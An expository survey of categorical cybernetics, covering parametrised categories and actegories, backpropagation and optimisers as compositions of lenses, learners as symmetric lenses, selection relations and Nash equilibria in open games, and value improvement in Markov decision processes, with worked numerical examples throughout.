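So far the parameters and the processes have come from the same category, but they don't have to. An actegory is a category C together with a monoidal category M that acts on it. *Actegories for the Working Amthematician* (Capucci and Gavranović, 2022) starts from simpler actions, such as numbers acting on vectors by scaling them. Scaling a vector by 3 and then by 2 is the same as scaling it by 6, and scaling by 1 does nothing. In an actegory, an object P of M acts on an object X of C to give another object of C, written P • X. Acting with P and then Q is the same as acting with Q ⊗ P, and acting with the unit of M leaves X unchanged, both up to a reversible arrow. A parametrised arrow is then an arrow P • X → Y. For example, C could contain random processes while M contains only ordinary functions. A player's moves could then have random consequences, but reparametrising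 the player's strategy could not introduce any randomness. The foundations paper uses actegories throughout, with one category of optics for the agents and another, possibly of mixed optics, for the arena.

### Placing parametrised processes side by side

Para must also support parallel composition, since most diagrams of games and networks put components side by side. Two parametrised arrows in parallel should have both parameters, just as two in sequence do. But this causes a problem with the interchange law, under which composing two pipelines in parallel gives the same result as pairing their stages and composing the pairs in sequence.

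Suppose one network has a layer with weights p followed by a layer with weights q, and another has a layer with weights s followed by a layer with weights t. Composing the layers of each network and then putting the networks side by side collects the weights as ((q, p), (t, s)). Pairing the first layers, pairing the second layers and then composing the pairs collects them as ((q, t), (p, s)). The two results aren't equal because the weights are in a different order, but they compute the same outputs once the weights are reordered to match.

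Capucci and colleagues avoided the problem in 2021 by assuming that the product of parameters is commutative, so that P ⊗ Q and Q ⊗ P are exactly the same object. They acknowledged that this is rare in practice. It fails even for ordinary pairs, since (3, 1) is different from (1, 3). They believed that the law held in general if the two results only had to match up to a reversible reshuffling of the parameters, but they didn't prove it. Capucci and Gavranović's work on actegories began as an attempt to find out what structure this needs. In April 2024, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto still wrote in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* that they believed Para had a symmetric monoidal structure, but that nobody had proved it.

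Capucci and Myers settled the question in a paper first released in October 2024 and since revised. They prove that Para has the expected parallel composition, including swaps, even without exact commutativity, provided that the parameters form a symmetric monoidal category whose action is compatible with placing processes side by side.

Capucci and Myers avoid directly checking that all the reshufflings agree with one another, which involves conditions they call "famously daunting". They instead show that Para is a case of a more general construction, which also works on categories that carry extra structure. If the categories it starts from have parallel composition, so does the result. The general construction also lets the set of parameters depend on the input, as when a player's legal moves depend on the board position.

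The missing proof mattered for string diagrams, because people rely on this law when they slide boxes past each other. The gap was no reason to doubt any particular network, since anyone could calculate the network's outputs directly.

### Double and triple categories

Capucci and Myers also argue that Para is most naturally a double category, which has two kinds of arrow and squares that relate them. In Para, the two kinds are the original arrows and the parametrised arrows. A square means that converting the input, parameter and output of one process gives another.

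For example, one heating controller might take gaps in degrees and give power in kilowatts, while a second uses tenths of a degree and watts. A gap of 3 degrees becomes 30 tenths, and a gain of 0.5 kilowatts per degree becomes 50 watts per tenth. The second controller then gives 1,500 watts, equal to the first controller's 1.5 kilowatts. The outputs agree in this way for every gap and gain, so the conversions form a square. Reparametrisation is the special case in which the input and output stay the same.

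Capucci and Myers (2023), in *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes*, observe that the bicategory of cybernetic processes describes how to join processes but not how to compare them. Their triple category has arrows in three directions: lenses, parametrised lenses and charts. Both maps of a chart run forward, whereas one of a lens's two maps runs backward. A chart can match the states of one system with the states of another, and rates of change with rates of change.

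This makes it possible to describe behaviour as well as wiring. One example in Capucci and Myers's slides is a system governed by a differential equation with a control, such as a room whose temperature depends on the boiler's power. Another system is a clock, whose only state is the time, which advances at a rate of 1. A map from the clock to the room assigns a temperature and a power to each moment, and is valid only if the temperature changes at the rate the equation requires. The valid maps are therefore exactly the possible histories of the controlled room. A similar map from a trivial process into a game picks out a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would do better by changing theirs alone.

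Brandon Shapiro and David Spivak separately built a double category called Org for dynamical systems that something else can control. Capucci and Myers show how it fits inside theirs, and take this as a sign that the two projects are converging on the same structure. Some of the conditions behind the triple category are claimed without proof in the slides. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) constructs a related triple category for systems with uncertain behaviour, in which charts can be nondeterministic but parametrised lenses are still deterministic.

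## Backpropagation as a functor

Fong and colleagues found that when two learning algorithms are combined, the second has to pass a message back to the first. Suppose the first algorithm learns functions from X to Y, the second learns functions from Y to Z, and the training data consist of inputs x with correct final outputs z. The second algorithm can train on the first one's output together with z, but the first has no target value of y because the data contain none. The message has to supply this target, so Fong and colleagues give every algorithm an extra function that calculates one for the algorithm before it.

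### Learners and requests

A learner from X to Y consists of a parameter set P and three functions:

implementation I : P × X → Y

update U : P × X × Y → P

request r : P × X × Y → X

The implementation makes a prediction from a parameter and an input. The update takes the current parameter and a training pair (x, y), and returns a new parameter. The request takes the same three things and returns a replacement for the input. If x is a picture and y is the label "cat", the request is a slightly more cat-like picture. Requests are used only when one learner follows another, in which case the later learner's request becomes the earlier learner's target.

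Now add a second learner from Y to Z, with parameter set Q, implementation J, update V and request s. Given parameters p and q and a training pair (x, z), write y = I(p, x) for the intermediate value and t = s(q, y, z) for the second learner's request. The composite has parameter set P × Q and

implementation: J(q, y)

update: (U(p, x, t), V(q, y, z))

request: r(p, x, t)

The second learner trains on (y, z) and the first trains on (x, t). Learners can also run side by side on separate data. If we ignore differences in how parameters are bracketed, learners form a symmetric monoidal category, which Fong and colleagues call Learn.

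In this definition, P can be any set, and the three functions don't have to involve derivatives. A learner is valid even if its update function ignores the data and always returns the old parameter.

### Two layers

Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a weight w. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of ε, gradient descent gives it

update: w − εx(wx − y)

request: x − w(wx − y)

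The bracketed term is the prediction minus the target. Multiplying it by x gives the gradient for the weight, and multiplying it by w gives the gradient for the input. The update subtracts a small fraction of the weight gradient from the weight, while the request subtracts the whole input gradient from the input.

Two such layers, joined in sequence, have weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5. The input is 2, the target is 5 and the step size is 0.01. The first layer outputs 6 and the second outputs 3.

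The second layer's training pair is (6, 5). Its prediction is 2 too low, so the gradient for its weight is −2 × 6 = −12, and the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.62. The layer's request is 6 − 0.5 × (−2) = 7, so the first layer's training pair is (2, 7). That layer's output of 6 is 1 too low, so the gradient for its weight is −1 × 2 = −2, and the weight rises from 3 to 3.02. The network now predicts 2 × 3.02 × 0.62, which is about 3.74.

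The usual method treats the network as one function and differentiates its loss, ½(w₁w₂x − z)². The derivative with respect to w₁ is (w₁w₂x − z) × w₂x, or −2 × 0.5 × 2 = −2. The derivative with respect to w₂ is (w₁w₂x − z) × w₁x, or −2 × 3 × 2 = −12. These are the same gradients, so the update is the same. The first layer's request, 2 − 3 × (6 − 7) = 5, also matches the result of subtracting the whole network's gradient with respect to the network's input from that input, 2 − (−3) = 5.

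The two methods agree because the request, 7, encodes a gradient as a target value. The first layer subtracts the 7 from its own output of 6 and gets −1, which is the derivative of the final loss with respect to the intermediate value (−2 × 0.5).

Fong and colleagues interpret a request as a corrected input that would have reduced the error. This is correct for the second layer alone, where an input of 7 gives 3.5, which is closer to the target of 5 than the original 3. But it is wrong for the whole network, because subtracting the whole gradient overshoots. Changing the input from 2 to the requested 5 gives a prediction of 7.5, which is further from the target than the original 3. The composition rule still holds, since an earlier layer uses the request only to recover a gradient.

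### The theorem

The theorem extends this agreement from multiplication to all differentiable functions with parameters. Fix a step size ε and an error function e(a, y), which compares a predicted number a with a target y. If the function I has several outputs, add up their errors and call the total E(p, x, y). Then I becomes a learner with

U(p, x, y) = p − ε∇ₚE(p, x, y)

r(p, x, y) = fₓ(∇ₓE(p, x, y))

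∇ₚE is the gradient with respect to the parameters, ∇ₓE is the gradient with respect to the inputs, and fₓ turns each number in ∇ₓE into a target. Fong and colleagues prove that this assignment is a functor from their version of Para, whose objects are spaces of lists of numbers and whose arrows are differentiable functions with parameters, to Learn. Composing two functions and then applying gradient descent gives the same update and request as applying gradient descent to each function and then composing the learners. The functor also preserves side-by-side composition. The proof mostly uses the chain rule.

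The function fₓ is the reason for the theorem's condition on the error. For any prediction a, the derivative of e with respect to the prediction must be an invertible function of the target, so that every possible gradient corresponds to exactly one target. With half the squared error, the derivative is a − y, so a gradient g corresponds to the target a − g, which is how −1 became 7.

The request depends on the error function. If e is (a − y)⁴/4, its derivative with respect to a is (a − y)³. In the two-layer example, the gradient is then −8 at the output and −4 at the intermediate value, and the request is 6 plus the cube root of 4, about 7.59. Fong and colleagues remark that requests resemble gradient descent steps only because of the choice of squared error.

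Some error functions fail the condition. The derivative of the absolute difference |a − y| is 1 or −1 wherever it exists, so no target corresponds to a gradient of −4. Cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers, has no derivative when a predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1. Fong and colleagues point out that requests still make sense for cross-entropy if training keeps the relevant values strictly between 0 and 1, but their theorem doesn't cover cross-entropy.

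The theorem lets a network be cut into parts anywhere, not only between layers. Fong and colleagues build a neuron from three basic learners: one multiplies by a weight, one adds a constant and one applies a fixed function called the activation. They join these with learners that copy and add numbers. If a copying learner sends the value 6 to two later learners whose requests are 7 and 8, their corrections are 1 and 2. Under squared error, the copying learner adds both corrections to 6, so its own request is 9.

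The theorem guarantees that the composite learner's update is the gradient descent update for the composite function, but not that this update improves the prediction. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the weights in the example become 3.2 and 1.7 and the prediction jumps from 3 to 10.88, much further from the target of 5. Composing the learners and differentiating the whole network both give this same bad update. Fong and colleagues say that they don't require an update to improve the prediction, or a series of updates to converge. The theorem also doesn't cover whether a trained network works on data outside its training set.

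### Passing gradients directly

In Learn, gradients must be sent indirectly, encoded as targets, because each learner has the error function and the update rule built into it and takes a target as input. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the model, the loss, the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into new weights) as separate parametrised lenses, and gradients pass between layers directly. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024), by the same group, extends this work.

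The backward pass of each layer is a reverse derivative. Cockett, Cruttwell and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse derivative categories*, gave axioms for an operation R that assigns to every arrow f : X → Y another arrow

R[f] : X × Y → X

For functions between lists of numbers, R[f](x, v) takes the point x and a rate of change v for each output, and returns the resulting rate for each input. It multiplies v by the transpose of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

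For the multiplication m(w, x) = wx, the reverse derivative is

R[m]((w, x), v) = (vx, vw)

The second layer of the example had weight 0.5 and input 6, and the loss changed at a rate of −2 per unit of output. This layer's reverse derivative gives (−12, −1). The −12 is feedback on the weight, and the −1 goes back to the first layer, which had weight 3 and input 2. The first layer's reverse derivative gives (−2, −3), and neither calculation produces a 7.

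The most important axiom is the reverse chain rule:

R[f ; g](x, v) = R[f](x, R[g](f(x), v))

The right-hand side is the rule for composing the backward passes of two lenses, here R[f] and R[g]. Pairing each function f with R[f] therefore gives a functor from the original category to its category of lenses, and it preserves composition because of the chain rule. Applying Para to both sides gives a functor from parametrised functions to parametrised lenses, which is the new form of the 2017 result.

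The invertibility condition is no longer required. Cruttwell and colleagues say that Fong and colleagues never justified it and that machine learning doesn't impose it in practice. Cross-entropy needs no special treatment, because the loss is a single component placed after the model and no layer has to convert a gradient into a target.

The older version contains a hint of the newer one. Fong and colleagues mention the error function e(a, y) = ay, which they considered an odd loss that gave an interesting structure. Its derivative with respect to a is y, so turning a gradient into a target leaves the gradient unchanged, and the request function is exactly the reverse derivative for the inputs.

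Cockett and colleagues list seven axioms. The first five cover the chain rule, sums of functions, sums of the rates passed backward, identities and projections, and pairs of functions. The last two cover properties of second derivatives. Gavranović (2024) shows in *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* that the first five follow from requiring a functor into lenses that preserves pairs and sums, provided the backward passes are additive. A gradient descent step doesn't use the last two because it uses only first derivatives, though methods based on second derivatives might need them.

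Cockett and colleagues also compare R with the forward derivative, which takes a small change in the inputs and returns the resulting change in the outputs. Every category with a reverse derivative has a forward one, but the converse fails without a way to reverse the direction of linear maps, as transposing does for a matrix. The direction of the derivative also affects speed. For a network with a million weights and a single loss, finding the whole gradient with forward derivatives alone can take a million passes, one for each weight, while a single reverse pass computes all of it.

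*Reverse Faà di Bruno's Formula for Cartesian Reverse Differential Categories* (2025) treats weights and inputs separately by using partial reverse derivatives, which differentiate with respect to one variable while holding the others fixed. These obey the same seven axioms, so the theory also covers differentiating a layer at fixed weights.

Besides smooth functions, the axioms apply to polynomials, including those over the two-element number system of 0 and 1, which Cruttwell and colleagues use to cover the training of Boolean circuits. The popular activation ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and has no derivative at zero, so it isn't a smooth function, and Fong and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it either. Cruttwell and colleagues include ReLU by adding a step function to the category and specifying a reverse derivative for it.

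They also wrote a Python library in which every layer is a pair of functions and composing layers produces the gradient calculation automatically. A network for recognising handwritten digits reached about the same accuracy as the same model in Keras, a standard deep-learning library. This is a sensible check that lens composition calculates usable gradients. There was no reason to expect higher accuracy than in Keras, since both train the model by gradient descent.

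### Optimisers on the parameter port

The optimiser is a second lens, attached to the parameter port by reparametrisation. For plain gradient descent its two passes are

forward: w ↦ w

backward: (w, w') ↦ w − w'

where w' is the feedback. The forward pass hands the weight to the network unchanged, and the backward pass subtracts the feedback from it. A separate learning-rate component supplies the step size by scaling what enters the backward pass from the right. Since reverse derivatives are additive and, for smooth functions, linear in the rates they receive, scaling the rates at the start has the same effect as scaling the feedback at the end. In the example, the two ports return −0.02 and −0.12 instead of −2 and −12, and subtracting these gives 3.02 and 0.62.

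Many optimisers have a memory. Momentum keeps a record of the last step and continues partly in the same direction. Cruttwell and colleagues handle this by widening the outer side of the optimiser to carry a stored step s as well as the weight:

forward: (s, w) ↦ w

backward: (s, w, w') ↦ (s', w + s'), where s' = γs − w'

The number γ sets how much of the last step to keep, and setting it to zero gives plain descent. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the stored steps start at zero. The first update is the same as before and leaves stored steps of 0.02 and 0.12. If the same training example is used again, plain descent raises the second weight from 0.62 to about 0.70 and the prediction from 3.74 to 4.22. Momentum adds 0.9 × 0.12 to the weight's change, so the weight reaches about 0.80 and the prediction 4.91. A third update with momentum raises the prediction to 6.01, which is past the target.

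The momentum formula in both Cruttwell and colleagues' paper and Gavranović's thesis has −γs instead of the usual +γs. With the minus sign, each step partly undoes the previous one, and the second prediction falls to 3.55 instead of rising to 4.91. This looks like a slip, but the rules of composition can't show which sign is right, because both versions are valid lenses with the same inputs and outputs.

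In plain descent and momentum, the forward pass just hands the weight to the network, but in Nesterov momentum it adjusts the weight first. It sends the network w + γs, which is roughly where momentum is about to move the weight, and the gradient is calculated there. After the first update in the example, the network would run with weights 3.038 and 0.728 while the optimiser still held 3.02 and 0.62. Cruttwell and colleagues say that programmers usually handle this lookahead in an ad hoc way, while in their framework it follows from composing lenses. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, has a similar form, with running averages of the gradients and their squares as its memory.

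Optimisers can also be combined in parallel. In a generative adversarial network, the generator's weights descend the gradient while the discriminator's ascend it, so placing a descent lens next to an ascent lens gives one optimiser for both networks. Some optimisers for two networks don't split into two in this way, and Cruttwell and colleagues give competitive gradient descent as an example.

Deep dreaming attaches the optimiser to the input port instead and leaves the weights fixed. For example, given a picture of a landscape and a network that recognises cats, it repeatedly adjusts the picture until the network classifies it as a cat. In the two-layer example the feedback on the input was −3, so a step size of 0.01 changes the input from 2 to 2.03 and the prediction from 3 to 3.045. The 2017 request of 5 overshot because it used a step size of 1 for the same adjustment.

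Making the optimiser a separate component also fixes an error in the 2017 theorem. Fong and colleagues count two parametrised functions as the same arrow if an invertible, differentiable relabelling of the parameters turns one into the other. Cruttwell and colleagues point out that the functor can send two such functions to different learners. For example, if the first weight is recorded in tens, 3 becomes 0.3. The network makes the same predictions, but its gradient for the relabelled weight is −20 instead of −2. At step size 0.01 the label moves from 0.3 to 0.5, which means a weight of 5, whereas the original network's weight moves from 3 to 3.02. The calculation for composing particular functions is still correct, and the only mistake is treating relabelled functions as equal. With optics the relabelling is itself a lens, which multiplies the weight by 10 on the way in and the feedback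 by 10 on the way out. This lens relates the two networks without making them equal.

### Learners as symmetric lenses

Learners have a second connection to lenses, through databases. A lens from X to Y whose backward pass returns a new x is a learner whose parameter set has one member, because the request function serves as *put*. *Lenses and Learners* (Fong and Johnson, 2019) extends this connection to the other learners.

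The first step is to treat the parameter and the input together as a database. The prediction is a view of it, and the training target is an edit to that view. In the example, the second layer's database is (0.5, 6) and its view is 3. When the view is changed to 5, *put* returns (0.62, 7), the updated weight and the request. So *get* is the implementation function, and *put* combines the update and request functions.

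These lenses don't join up, however. The first learner gives a lens from P × X to Y and the second gives one from Q × Y to Z, and Y isn't Q × Y. Fong and Johnson therefore use symmetric lenses, which synchronise two systems when each has information that the other lacks. For example, two address books might list the same people, one with phone numbers and the other with birthdays. A symmetric lens has a common source and two ordinary lenses, one for each system. For a learner the arrangement is

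X ← P × X → Y

The right-hand lens is the one just described. The left-hand lens extracts the input x, and replacing x leaves the parameter unchanged. This makes it one of Bancilhon and Spyratos's update rules, with the parameter as the constant complement.

Fong and Johnson prove that this translation is a functor from Learn to a category of symmetric lenses, and that it sends different learners to different lenses. Composing the symmetric lenses reproduces the formulas for composing learners, including the use of one learner's request as another's target. They also relax the definition of equality between learners. Fong and colleagues had required a one-to-one match between the parameter sets, but the newer definition lets several parameters correspond to one if they make the same predictions and requests and their updates also correspond. Database researchers already defined equality between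 symmetric lenses this way. *General Supervised Learning as Change Propagation with Delta Lenses*, also from 2019, extends the idea to learning transformations between complex structured models rather than lists of numbers.

The comparison with databases suggests laws for learners. For a learner, GetPut requires that a correct prediction change nothing. If the target for the second layer had been 3, the weight would have stayed at 0.5 and the request would have been 6. Gradient descent with squared error always satisfies this law, but momentum doesn't, because a stored step keeps moving the weights even after the prediction is right.

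PutGet is much more demanding. It requires the updated learner, when run on the requested input, to produce the target exactly. The second layer's new weight and request give 0.62 × 7 = 4.34, but the target is 5. Fong and Johnson call this law too strong for neural networks, which learn in small increments.

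## Players and equilibrium

In the earlier examples, an optimiser took the current weights and some feedback and returned new weights. In classical game theory, game theorists take a proposed strategy for every player and check whether anyone could do better by changing theirs alone. The theory has no comparable rule for how the players arrived at those strategies or what they would try next.

This check also needs more information than a learner gets. When a network outputs 6, the training program returns a response only to that 6. A prisoner who cooperated and received a payoff of 2 also has to know that defecting would have brought 3. Capucci and colleagues therefore put a selection relation on a game's parameter port, where a learner has an optimiser.

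### Selection relations

Let X be the set of choices open to an agent and R the set of outcomes. A context is a function k : X → R that gives the outcome of each choice. A selection relation is a set ε of pairs (x, k), and the agent accepts the choice x in the context k if (x, k) belongs to ε.

The most common selection relation is argmax, which describes an agent who maximises a number:

(x, k) ∈ argmax if k(x) ≥ k(x') for every x' in X

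A prisoner whose opponent cooperates has the context k(C) = 2, k(D) = 3, where C means cooperating and D means defecting. A maximiser accepts only D. If two choices tie for the best outcome, a maximiser accepts both.

Other goals give other relations. Someone content with any payoff of at least 2 would accept either move in the same context. Outcomes also don't have to be numbers. *The algebra of predicting agents* (2018) concerns agents who accept x when k(x) = x, like a forecaster who wants their forecast to come true when publishing it affects the result.

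The choice and the context are both lenses. Here 1 denotes a set with one member. A lens from (1, 1) to (X, R) picks out one x in its forward pass, and its backward pass can only return the one member of 1, so the lens amounts to a choice of x. A lens from (X, R) to (1, 1) discards x in its forward pass and calculates an outcome from x in its backward pass, so it amounts to a function k : X → R. Category theorists call the first lens a state and the second a costate.

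Composing a state with a costate of the same object gives a lens from (1, 1) to (1, 1), and only one such lens exists. The composite therefore loses both the choice and its outcome, so a selection relation keeps the state and costate as a pair. Treating contexts as lenses makes it possible to calculate them by composition. Everything around a player's decision, including the other players' moves and the final payoffs, combines into a single costate.

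### The Nash product

Now suppose that two agents choose x from X and y from Y, with selection relations ε and δ. Their joint context k takes the pair (x, y) to a pair of outcomes, one for each agent. Holding y fixed gives the first agent a context of their own, k_y, which takes each possible x to the first agent's outcome. Holding x fixed gives the second agent the context k_x. The Nash product of the two relations is

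ε ⊠ δ = {((x, y), k) : (x, k_y) ∈ ε and (y, k_x) ∈ δ}

Each agent accepts their own choice given the other's. If both relations are argmax, x and y are best replies to each other, which is the definition of a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, where "pure" means that the players don't randomise. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, writes this as "Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax" and concludes that Nash equilibrium is a derived concept, not a primitive one.

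When agents can choose randomly, their choices can be correlated. At a traffic light, for example, one driver goes exactly when the other stops. Capucci and colleagues exclude correlated choices from the Nash product, which they intend as a model of players who choose without communicating.

### The prisoner's dilemma with one agent or two

The payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma were these, with the first player's payoff given first:

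| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Capucci and colleagues represent each decision as a parametrised lens that only passes a move from its parameter port out to the right, and a payoff from the right back out through the parameter port. They put two of these lenses side by side and close the right-hand end with the payoff table, which is a costate. The result takes in two moves at its parameter port and returns two payoffs.

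In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a separate argmax player is attached to each half of the port. Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the Nash product accepts only mutual defection.

The modified game keeps the same moves and payoff table and changes only the wiring of the agents, so that one agent sets both moves. A lens on the parameter port passes the pair of moves down unchanged and adds the two payoffs on the way back up, and an argmax agent sits above the lens. The totals are 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 when one player defects and 2 for mutual defection, so the agent accepts only mutual cooperation.

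Capucci and colleagues call an outcome with the largest total payoff Hicks optimal. This is stronger than Pareto optimality, which requires only that nobody could gain without someone else losing. The outcome where one player cooperates and the other defects is Pareto optimal here, because any change would lower the defector's payoff, but its total payoff of 3 is too low to be Hicks optimal.

Whether a single agent chooses mutual cooperation depends on the payoffs, though. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the totals would be 4 for mutual cooperation and 5 for one defection, so a single agent would make one player defect. Adding the payoffs is also the modeller's decision. Capucci (2023) points out in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* that there is a standard way to break a coalition into separate players but no standard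 way to form one, since its members have to agree on how to divide the payoffs.

Even when two players always receive identical rewards, putting both of their decisions under one player's control can change the equilibria. Suppose two people each go left or right, and each gets 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right, and 0 otherwise. Going left together is an equilibrium for two separate players, because either would get 0 by switching alone. It is not an equilibrium for a single player who controls both moves, because switching both to right raises the reward from 1 to 2. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with two game trees. In the first, three players make one decision each, and two of them always receive identical rewards. In the second, a single player makes both of those players' decisions and can change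 them together, which eliminates one of the first game's equilibria.

Ghani extends the Nash product to approximate equilibria. A choice is acceptable to within ε if the agent would accept it after some change of at most ε to each payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, an ε of 0.5 is enough to make all four outcomes approximate equilibria, because defecting never gains a player more than 1. Lowering the payoff from defecting by 0.5 and raising the payoff from cooperating by 0.5 cancels that gain.

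For games with finitely many moves, Ghani proves that the approximate equilibria of a Nash product can be found by approximating each player's relation separately and then taking the product. This surprised Ghani, who saw no reason why approximation should respect how a game is put together. When one game follows another, every approximate equilibrium of the whole consists of approximate equilibria of the parts, but Ghani thinks the converse is unlikely to be provable.

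### What changes from open games

The open games of Ghani and colleagues have a forward pass, a backward pass and an equilibrium function, which takes a context and returns the set of strategies that are equilibria in it.

Every parametrised lens with a selection relation determines an open game of this kind. Composing the lens with the initial state on the left and the payoff function on the right gives a function from strategies to rewards. This function is a context for the selection relation, and the game's equilibria are the strategies that the agents accept in that context. Capucci and colleagues show that the translation is a functor, so joining two games before or after translating them gives the same result.

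The translation doesn't work in reverse, because the equilibrium function of an open game can be any function of the right type. For example, it could accept a strategy only when some move that no strategy can produce would have a positive payoff. No selection relation on the same strategies could do this, since its context contains only the rewards that the available strategies would bring. The new construction is therefore narrower, but unlike the older definition, it makes the agents' rewards explicit.

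In the older open games, a decision and the agent making it were a single component with the maximising built in, so two decisions behaved like two players even when the modeller meant them to belong to one person. In the left-right game, "both left" would wrongly have been an equilibrium even if one person made both decisions. The new construction also fixes this by separating decisions from agents. The modeller can first build the arena out of decisions and then attach one agent to as many of them as necessary.

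The companion paper on game trees uses this separation to translate games with and without hidden moves, and the translation preserves their equilibria. It also calls selection functions, which are selection relations in another notation, "highly non-compositional". Most operations that combine arenas don't extend correctly to the agents' goals, so the paper recommends finishing the arena before choosing the selection functions. This weakens the original promise of building a game's equilibria from its parts, though many games have an obvious choice of selection function once the arena is complete.

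### Updating and equilibrium

In *From open learners to open games*, Hedges (2019) makes the resemblance between learners and players precise by constructing a functor from Fong and colleagues' category of learners to the category of open games. Parameters become strategies, the implementation function becomes the forward pass, and the request function becomes the backward pass. The update function becomes the best-response relation, so the "best response" to the current weights is the set of weights that gradient descent would produce next. Each weight behaves as if a different player controlled it.

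An equilibrium of such a game is a set of weights that the update leaves unchanged, but these weights aren't always good. Suppose both weights of the two-layer network are zero, so that it predicts 0 when the target is 5. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so both gradients are zero and the weights stay at zero. Changing one weight alone leaves the prediction at 0, although changing both could improve it.

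Hedges suggests that elementary machine learning and elementary game theory differ significantly only in their feedback, since a learner receives one response and a player receives a whole payoff function. Capucci's 2023 paper closes this gap by sending whole payoff functions backward through the game. Capucci, who co-authored the 2021 construction, also criticises it because a selection relation is only a label on the parameter port. According to the 2021 paper itself, an agent should be a system plugged into that port, so Capucci concludes that these games "have no agents".

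In Capucci's version, each player is a lens that takes the current strategy and a payoff function and returns a set of best replies. At mutual cooperation, each prisoner receives a payoff function that gives 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. At mutual defection, the function gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Each prisoner returns "defect" in both cases. Capucci proves that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is among the best replies to itself.

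This puts players and optimisers in nearly the same form, except that splitting a payoff function between two players loses information. When both people in the left-right game are going left, the full payoff function includes the 2 they would get by both going right, but the separate function each player receives contains only 1 for staying and 0 for switching. Splitting a network's gradient between two weights loses nothing, because the gradient is just a list with one rate for each weight.

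Although the equilibrium condition can be written as "a best reply to itself", Hedges warns that repeating best replies typically doesn't lead to equilibrium. If one person starts by going left and the other right, and each then switches to the best reply to the other's last move, they swap sides forever and never reach either of the game's two equilibria.

Small steps sometimes work better than best responses. Hedges took a model of two competing firms and replaced each firm's best response with one step of gradient descent, and the firms quickly reached the market equilibrium. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing, so each firm's equilibrium output is 4. If both firms start at 1 and take steps of 0.1 times the gradient of their own profit, they move to 1.9, then 2.53, and gradually approach 4. If they step by the full gradient, they jump from 1 to 10, and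 their distance from equilibrium doubles with every step. Only the step size differs between the two cases, so the game, its equilibrium and the wiring don't determine whether the firms reach equilibrium.

Recent results connect the learning process to the equilibrium condition for particular games and update rules. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) studies two standard rules that don't always converge. In fictitious play, players best-respond to their opponents' past behaviour. In the replicator dynamic, strategies that do better than average become more common. The paper gives a computational test for which cycles are stable under each rule. Learning can settle into a stable cycle, which no equilibrium condition describes.

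*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) reports a more positive result for games that are close to potential games. In a potential game, a single function tracks every player's gain from switching strategies. In the near-potential games with three or more players, simultaneous best responses reached a Nash equilibrium substantially faster than gradient-based methods, with comparable payoffs.

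Categorical cybernetics links equilibrium and learning most directly in software. The Institute for Categorical Cybernetics' *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) describes how its researchers adapted software for checking equilibria to learn prices for competing airlines. They replaced the yes-or-no answer at the parameter port with a payoff and attached an optimiser. Learning has strong convergence guarantees when the other airline's pricing policy is fixed but few when both airlines learn at once, although the researchers say the method usually works well in practice.

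## Control and reinforcement learning

In a control problem, each action changes the situation the controller faces next. If a heating controller runs the boiler hard now, the room will be warmer in ten minutes. Judging an action therefore requires an estimate of all its later consequences, which control theorists usually calculate backward, from later states to earlier ones.

### Markov decision processes

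The standard model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set X of states, a set A of actions, a transition function f and a reward function U. If the system is in state x and the controller takes action a, the system moves to f(x, a) and the controller receives the reward U(x, a). The transition can also be random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

A policy π is a function from states to actions. Starting from x₀ and following π produces a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with total reward

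V_π(x₀) = U(x₀, π(x₀)) + γU(x₁, π(x₁)) + γ²U(x₂, π(x₂)) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. V_π is the value function of the policy π, and the controller tries to find the policy with the highest values.

Every term after the first contains a γ, so the total equals the first reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Dynamic programming, the classical method for solving these problems, turns this observation into two update rules:

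value improvement: V'(x) = U(x, π(x)) + γV(f(x, π(x)))

policy improvement: π'(x) = the action a that maximises U(x, a) + γV(f(x, a))

Value improvement and policy improvement are both Bellman operators, which improve a value estimate or a policy by looking one step ahead. Policy iteration repeats value improvement until the values settle, then improves the policy once and starts again. Value iteration alternates one step of value improvement with one step of policy improvement.

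*Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2022) compares policy iteration and value iteration on a four-by-four grid where only the top left square carries a reward, of 1. Suppose the episode ends there, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the first policy is to go up from every square. Policy iteration takes three rounds of value improvement to fill in the left column with 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and only then changes the policy. Value iteration changes the policy in every round, so the values spread down and to the right at the same time and reach the opposite corner, six moves away, after six rounds.

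### Value improvement as composition

A policy determines a lens from (X, R) to (X, R), where R is the set of real numbers:

forward: x ↦ f(x, π(x))

backward: (x, v) ↦ U(x, π(x)) + γv

The forward pass moves the system one step. The number v returned from the right estimates the total reward from the next state onwards. The backward pass discounts v and adds the current reward.

An estimated value function V assigns a number to each state, so it is a costate, like the payoff table that closed the right-hand end of the prisoner's dilemma. Composing the lens with V sends x forward to the next state, evaluates V there, and passes the number back through the lens. The result, U(x, π(x)) + γV(f(x, π(x))), is the value improvement rule, which the paper summarizes as "value improvement is optic precomposition".

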